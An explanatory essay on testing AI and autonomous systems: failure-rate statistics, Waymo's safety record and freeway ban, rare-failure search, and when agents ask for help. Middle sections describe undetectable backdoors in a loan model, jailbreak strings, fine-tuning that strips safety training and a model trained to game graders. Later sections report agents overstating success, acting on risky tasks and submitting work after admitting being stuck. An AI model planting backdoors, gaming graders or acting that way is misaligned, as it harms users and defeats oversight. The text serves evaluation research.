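A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system with that rate, used a million times a day, would fail about 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. If one of $n$ trials fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the testers need about 4.7 million trials to make the same claim.

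The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of situations as real use, and that somebody notices every failure. An AI agent that passes the same thousand tasks 3,000 times has not passed three million independent trials, and it could still fail on the first new task a customer gives it.

### How many miles would a car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

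That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. Suppose instead that the cars do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers do. If $H$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the cars' true rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed to demonstrate the difference is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles}.$$

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The hundred cars would now need 518 years. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate, but at least 275 million are needed even if the cars never kill anyone.

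Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they take far fewer miles to study. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles of driving.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has already deployed them, so the evidence about deaths arrives after the public has taken the risk. Kalra accepted this and wrote that widespread deployment would be the true test.

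### What does Waymo's record support?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has come closest to carrying out that test. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for average human drivers in the same areas. Multiplying those rates by the distance gives these approximate counts:

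| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo had only about three crashes, its true rate is unlikely to correspond to more than nine crashes, which is less than a sixth of the human figure.

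The comparison might still be unfair. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and show the same 82% reduction. Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. But in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

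Waymo produced these figures itself, apart from the insurance study, on which it collaborated. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did an outside check using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven few miles there.

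There is strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it operated on city streets up to mid-2026, injured far fewer people than average human drivers would have over the same distance. Several stronger claims need evidence that the mileage doesn't provide.

Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

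Waymo's 271 million miles pool many software versions, so they may not reflect the safety of the one now on the road. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the technology may look different today from when the cars drove many of those miles. Suppose one version covers 16 million miles before an update replaces it. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a comparison, but only three or four serious ones. Even zero serious crashes would therefore barely be statistically significant evidence that the version was safer than human drivers, and one crash would make the result insignificant. An update that made serious crashes more likely could replace a good version before anyone could detect the difference from crash counts. Waymo relies on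 separate checks before each release, including simulation, to catch such updates.

Where and when the cars drive also affects the comparison. Waymo decides which cities to enter, and none of those in the data gets much snow. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which removes one source of bias, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a taxi service could look worse than it is if it gives many night rides, or better if it gives few. Most importantly, the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to include.

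The human baseline is an average over all drivers, including drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. This is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce injuries. It doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver, which matters to passengers who drive that way themselves. Waymo can't answer that question from crash statistics because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and they attribute much of the fall to better-designed vehicles.

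### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), said that repeated incursions into active work zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

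The crash figures are consistent with the ban because an injury-crash rate counts only crashes that injure someone. A car that drives through a closed lane and misses the workers doesn't add to it. The figures also leave out freeways, and they can't show whether people make this mistake more or less often because they include no human rate for it.

Fox News, citing Waymo's filing, reports one entry into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones into active construction lanes. The software either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the update began on 16 June and the cars started returning to freeways on 25 June. Sataua reports that passenger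 rides gradually returned from late July. By November, cars with the update were driving into closures again.

Seven cars made the same mistake on one day because they ran the same software. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly, but identical cars are likely to fail together at the same cones. Their trials are therefore far from independent, and a bound that treats every car as a separate trial is too optimistic.

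Counting miles also overstates how much a company knows about a rare situation. For construction closures, $n$ in the rule of three is the number of closures the cars have met. Suppose the repaired software handled 600 closures correctly in tests. Under the rule, the error rate could still be as high as 0.5% per closure, or three entries in the next 600, however many million miles the cars had driven on open road.

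In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. The second recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, another situation that is rare per mile and serious when it happens.

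### Searching for rare failures

If failures are rare, testers learn nothing from most random tests. Simulation lets engineers put the system into difficult situations far more often than they would occur by chance. Engineers use the three main methods for different purposes: importance sampling to estimate how often the system fails, adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely way it could fail, and adversarial search to look for any way it could fail.

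Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a situation $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet, and somebody steps out from behind a van. Each condition occurs independently on one trip in 100, so the true failure rate is one in a million. Random simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. An engineer can instead make each condition occur in half of all runs. All three then coincide in one run in eight, so 800 runs produce about 100 crashes. To correct for this, each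 crash gets the weight $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$, and the estimate is $100 \times 0.000008 / 800$, or one in a million. This gives the same precision with less than a hundred-thousandth of the runs.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the engineer overlooks a cause of crashes. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets a lorry with a mirrored tank, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and the engineer hasn't thought to make such lorries more common in the tests. The true failure rate is about 101 in a million. But there is a 92% chance that 800 runs will include no mirrored lorry, and the engineer would then report one in a million with an apparently small margin of error.

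Testers therefore have to identify dangerous conditions before they have many failures to learn from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed using weaker versions of the same agent, saved earlier in its training, which failed much more often. They trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting situations were dangerous, then tested the finished agent mostly in those situations. In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid, this method found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours instead of days. It works less well if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't.

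In a 2023 paper in Nature, Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test automated cars. The simulated vehicles drove normally most of the time and made dangerous moves when these were most informative. The researchers removed uneventful stretches of driving, which contain almost no information about crashes, from the training data. They tested a real automated car on physical test tracks amid this virtual traffic, and reported that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

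Adaptive stress testing treats the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner controls the car's surroundings, choosing at each step how a pedestrian moves, for example, and how much noise the sensors pick up. It looks for the sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that solves

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}.$$

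The sum is the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so the search favors likely accidents over unlikely ones. A pedestrian who hesitates and then crosses while the camera is slightly off scores higher than one who sprints into the side of the car. When a run ends without a crash, the learner receives a penalty that grows with how far the car missed the pedestrian, so it can still learn which changes bring it closer to a crash.

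Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method in 2015 to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, and found likely sequences of events that ended in near mid-air collisions. In 2018 Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than an older tree-search method did, with fewer simulator runs. Engineers can use the result to decide which accident to fix first, but not to estimate the overall failure rate, because thousands of individually unlikely accidents can together be more probable than the most likely one.

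Adversarial search looks for any situation that makes a system fail, however unlikely that situation is. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used it on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though it played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could beat it. It won by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge certain large encircled groups of stones, a flaw that millions of training games against itself had not removed. A human player learned the attack and used it to beat a top program without a computer's help. Researchers later tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

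An input that an attacker finds may be so odd that it would never come up by accident. This matters less for a system that people will attack on purpose, or one with so many users that odd inputs turn up anyway. All three methods also depend on the simulator, which may contain crashes that couldn't happen on a real road and will certainly lack some that could. If a search finds no failures, the system might be safe or the search might have been weak. The rule of three gives no guarantee here, because the attempts weren't random samples of real use.

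### What inputs and outputs cannot reveal

A test can show what a system did on the inputs somebody tried, but not why it did it. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays performed worse on images from an outside hospital. Networks of this kind could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy, and because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the source helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers mapped which parts of the image influenced the network and found that one was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. More tests at the original hospitals would have kept showing that the network worked there.

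Recent language models often detect when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

The firmest limit on black-box testing comes from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and can set off with a secret trigger. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find.

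Suppose a bank pays a firm to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The firm trains the network honestly, then adds a check for a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The altered network looks for a signature in digits that hardly matter, such as the cents in an applicant's income and expenses. If those digits are a valid signature of the rest of the application, it approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

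Anyone with the key can now get any loan approved by changing some amounts by a few cents. However many applications the bank tests, it will see a difference from the honest version only if one happens to contain a valid signature. Finding a valid signature without the key would mean forging it, and banks and software companies already rely on forgery being infeasible. Seeing one successful trigger doesn't help the bank find others, because the signature is valid only for that application.

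An inspector who could read this network would probably notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues built another backdoor that survives inspection. It applies to a simple type of network in which the first layer's coefficients are random and training sets only the last layer. The firm draws the random coefficients from a secretly skewed distribution, which nobody without the key can feasibly tell from ordinary noise. An inspector with every coefficient and all the training data would not find the backdoor, provided that a mathematical problem related to those used in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

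How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether a developer might plant a flaw on purpose. Nobody planted the construction-zone errors or the accidental deletions by AI agents. The proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone inspecting the network covers only simple networks, and nobody has extended it to the way companies train large language models. The bank can also defend itself without finding the backdoor. If it rounds every amount to the nearest hundred dollars before running the network, it destroys the signature. This works because the bank controls the input and has guessed where the signature might be.

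### The case for letting auditors look inside

The theorem still leaves a large difference between an auditor who can only send a model inputs, which is called black-box access, and one with more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for more in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They describe white-box access, which lets the auditor work with the model's coefficients and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to such things as its training data, code and internal test results.

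White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. With the coefficients, a program can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the results to choose changes that make a failure more likely. A black-box tester has to rely on trial and error. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used such calculations on open language models to find gibberish-like strings that made the models comply with harmful requests when added to them. Some of these strings also worked on commercial models whose coefficients the researchers had never seen. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore try attacks developed on a similar open model, but can't be sure that they are the worst ones for the model under audit.

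Auditors who can retrain a model can also check whether it lacks a dangerous ability or merely declines to use it, which a refusal alone doesn't show. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo much of its safety training. OpenAI offered retraining to customers at the time, so customers could do this without seeing the model's weights.

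In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective of giving the kinds of answers that it had learned would score well with the automatic graders used in training, even where users would not want them. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's coefficients and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is suggestive at best, because only one team was limited to talking to the model. The successful teams also had both the coefficients and the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading the network helped compared with reading the data.

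Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors a model's coefficients, because anyone who stole a copy would have the product and could use it to do harm. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work without taking a copy away, either on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their calculations on the model and returns only the results.

A harder objection is that auditors may not understand what they find. Ladner and Althoff's bounds on GPT-2 suggest that the labels researchers attach to parts of a network can be unreliable even in a small, old model. An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden objective inside a model has learned something, but nobody can yet quantify how much. Trials without failures do at least give a numerical upper bound on the failure rate, as long as the assumptions behind the rule of three hold.

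## Can a system tell when it should stop and ask for help?

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a disk that it takes for a test copy. If the disk turns out to hold customers' records, the company loses $100,000. Asking somebody costs about $5 of that person's time. If $p$ is the probability that this is the wrong disk, the agent should ask whenever

$$p \times 100{,}000 > 5,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 1 in 20,000. An agent that is 99.9% sure should still ask, because the remaining risk costs $100 on average. The rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If the person would catch only half of the wrong deletions, a question is worth half as much and the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000.

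The agent's choice then depends on its estimate of $p$. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the agent estimates it at 1 in 50,000, it goes ahead without asking, which saves $5 but has an expected cost of $100. Such an error is hard to catch. By the rule of three, confirming that a risk is below 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 similar decisions without a mistake. Few companies have records of that many decisions, and precedents tend to be rarest for the most dangerous ones.

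The rule also works only when somebody can afford the losses. A million actions that each carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 lead to about 50 losses, or $5 million, which is what a million questions would have cost. A large company might be indifferent between the two. But if a single loss would kill somebody, the relevant figure is the chance of getting through all million actions without one, which is practically zero at that level of risk.

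### Is the stated confidence right?

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. When it reports 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. They reduced it to 1.3 points with temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The engineer picks the number that fits best on a set of held-out examples, so the correction assumes that later cases resemble those examples. When Ovadia and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images with blur and noise, calibration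 got worse as the corruption increased, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped most, but calibration still got worse.

Language models can state a probability of success, but AI agents usually state one that is much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated the chance of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. When judging finished attempts, a GPT model predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude predicted 61% against 27%. Gemini's average estimate was 99% when it was asked before the work began.

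Models also lower their confidence too little when a task is hard or going badly. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the attempts would succeed. By the end, it had fallen only to 65%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model predicted a lower success rate on the harder of two task sets, but its prediction fell by less than its actual success rate. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

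These errors are tens of percentage points, while the decision about the disk depends on 0.005 of a percentage point. The experiments only covered agents' estimates of their success at a task, and most failures harm nobody. But an agent that is wrong about whether its program works is unlikely to estimate precisely how likely much rarer events are.

Training can improve calibration. One method penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual estimate. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier work of this kind trained models to judge single answers, not to predict whether a long task would succeed.

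### Deciding without an exact probability

Selective prediction only requires a system to rank cases by its confidence. The system answers the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those. Varying the confidence threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, which an engineer can use to choose a threshold. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv chose one for a network that labels photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. With 99.9% certainty, the error rate was below 2% when the network answered only about 60% of the pictures.

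A system can be badly overconfident and still rank its cases well by how likely it is to be right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' stated confidence useful for ranking but not as a probability. But in the study of programming tasks, successes and failures had almost the same distribution of confidence scores, so no threshold would have separated them well. The guarantee on the error rate also holds only for the mix of cases used to set the threshold. If the pictures get darker and the threshold isn't reset, the risk of error rises.

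A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how far an input lies from the training data, and the system asks for help when the distance is large. One common test mixes pictures of the kind a network was trained on with pictures from another collection. When Liang and colleagues set their 2017 detector, ODIN, to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for a simple confidence threshold.

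Test results for detectors of unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on which inputs the testers choose. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models rated pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more probable than the photographs. A detector can also miss a danger that looks ordinary. For example, a command to delete a disk looks much the same whether the disk holds test data or customers' bookings.

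Robots can also use conformal prediction, which some verifiers use to bound a network's outputs, to decide when to ask for help. Ren and colleagues (2023) built a system called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot lists its options and scores them. It keeps every option that scores above a cutoff, and asks for help if more than one remains. The cutoff is calculated from past examples with known right answers, and is low enough that the robot keeps the right option in, say, 95% of cases. Ren and colleagues reported that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than other approaches.

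The method works with any model, however poorly calibrated, because a worse model leaves more options and so makes the robot ask more often. It assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. The 95% is an average, so it would still hold if the robot were right 99% of the time in nine kitchens out of ten and 59% of the time in the tenth. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 takes at least 19,999 examples. With fewer, the only cutoff that meets the guarantee keeps every option, so the robot always asks.

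These methods ask only how reliable the machine is, but the person can be wrong too. In learning to defer, the system estimates both and passes a case on when

$$\Pr(\text{person is right} \mid x) > \Pr(\text{system is right} \mid x),$$

with an allowance for the cost of the person's time. A system that is 60% sure should keep the case if the available expert gets such cases right only half the time. In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues tested a method called CoDoC on past breast-cancer screenings from the United Kingdom. It learned from earlier cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to use the doctors'. Compared with the usual practice of two readers and an arbiter, it produced 25% fewer false alarms, missed no more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%.

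CoDoC needs records of what both the doctors and the AI decided, along with the true diagnosis. Its deferral rule can go out of date if a new scanner changes the AI's accuracy, or if new staff or a long shift changes the doctors'. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an AI agent that can hand a task to a stronger model. Its simulations confirmed that the benefit depends on calibration, since a weaker model that wrongly estimates it is on course keeps the task.

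### Why an agent that must try everything meets disaster

All of these methods draw on past cases. A system learning from scratch has none, and some mistakes end the experiment.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment that follows computable rules. They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a point where it no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself. They assumed only that the real environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever.

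The proof starts with an agent that gives up on some course of action after nine attempts. The agent has to allow for an environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the tenth attempt brings perfect reward forever. If it never makes that attempt, it breaks its guarantee in that environment. It must therefore keep trying every course of action indefinitely. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ on each attempt, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

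A learner can escape this result by weighing the risks and deciding to stop exploring, though it may then never find the best policy. The theorem shows that no agent can be both safe and guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour everywhere, so designers have to aim for something weaker. Cohen and colleagues suggest doing at least as well as a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that chooses the action whenever the agent defers.

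Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does this. It holds many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and gives each a probability. It then works as follows:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold a share β of its belief, for example 99%.
2. It finds the policy whose worst result across those models is best.
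3. It picks one guess about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better than the cautious policy by more than a random margin, it defers. It also defers if every option could lead to zero reward.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the deletion of a production database. Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent initially gives to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops for ever once $E$ happens. Then the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

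$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

As long as $E$ hasn't happened, this pessimistic world-model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers, and causing $E$ always looks worthless to the agent. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is, so this approach doesn't need a complete list of harms.

The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the real world and the mentor's policy. It doesn't assume that the mentor is skilled, but the mentor can still cause $E$, so the protection depends on the mentor. The theorem also requires extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 99.999999%. An agent this pessimistic avoids new events, good or bad. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent can run only with very simple sets of models, and they give no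 limit on how many questions it asks before it starts asking less often.

### How often does a learner have to ask?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives bounds for an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it over all $T$ steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

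The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero as $T$ grows, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to learn what is safe in another.

For example, take 10,000 sections in which a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, where it guesses and is wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving a million steps is about $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000. Yet if a question costs $5 and a failure costs $100,000, the expected loss from any single action is at most $5, so no single action is risky enough to justify asking.

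The agent can do better if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's policy. It then follows such an algorithm, but before taking an action, it checks how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended that action. If the distance is above a set limit, it asks for help. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, since an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a very similar one. Plaut and colleagues proved that the total added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then both go to zero as $T$ grows.

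That result concerned only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to agents that also have to earn reward, in surroundings where an action can permanently close off options. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

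where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The share of steps with a question therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, over a million steps this is about 3% for one feature, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten features, getting down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. The agent becomes self-sufficient in theory, but a robot with a camera would be asking for its whole working life.

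These rates are for an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it data beforehand would lower the rates a lot. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfect measurements of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is realistic when the agent is about to delete a disk but not when a car is a second away from a crash.

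### Do AI agents ask at the right moments?

A language-model agent starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it should need far fewer questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask the ones they do need. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. One request was to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, without saying how fast a quick stop is. Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question was about one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts:

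| Model | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, every model succeeded less than 10% of the time when it had to ask for help. The test is deliberately strict, since a task counts as solved only if the agent fills every gap. If an agent notices each gap 61% of the time, it would notice all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time, assuming the gaps are independent. Ordinary requests usually have fewer gaps, and a sensible guess often fills them.

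The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Agents also had to explore before they could identify what to ask. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read just the request, so requiring agents to ask all their questions at the start would miss most gaps.

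*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to refuse or stop, using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. An agent should complete one version and hold back on the other, for instance because two records contradict each other. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, almost tied with Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59% of the others.

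They were no more careful in tasks where an action would change something, correctly holding back in 58.5% of them, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. The size of the possible damage also made little difference to how Ji and colleagues' maintenance agents behaved. Both results conflict with the $5 rule, under which an agent should ask more readily as the stakes rise.

When the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low.

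Newer models ask for clarification more often, but the improvement is uneven. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored assistants on whether they asked clarifying questions when they should. The average was 24%, but the four newest models scored between 62% and 81%. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

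Training can improve how a model asks for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, adding 0.3 points to its reward for each question about a real gap in the information it had and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model also received a reward for the share of gaps it found. Its questions and its success rate both improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing missing information.

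### The price of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything is slower than a person doing the work. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on how relevant their questions are as well as how many gaps they find. An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps scores 14.5%.

When dangers are rare, a system will unavoidably ask irrelevant questions. Suppose one action in 20,000 is disastrous, and a good detector flags 95% of the disastrous actions and 5% of the harmless ones. In a million actions it raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 47 or 48, about one in 1,050, are real. If a disaster costs $100,000, checking an alarm can prevent an average loss of about $95 and costs $5, so by the rule the person should check all of them. This holds only if the person catches more than about one in 19 of the real dangers, and somebody who has approved a thousand harmless requests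 in a row may no longer be reading them.

Agents can also compete for the same person's help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing fact or ask that person. The best policy depends on how many searches have already failed. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, since it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

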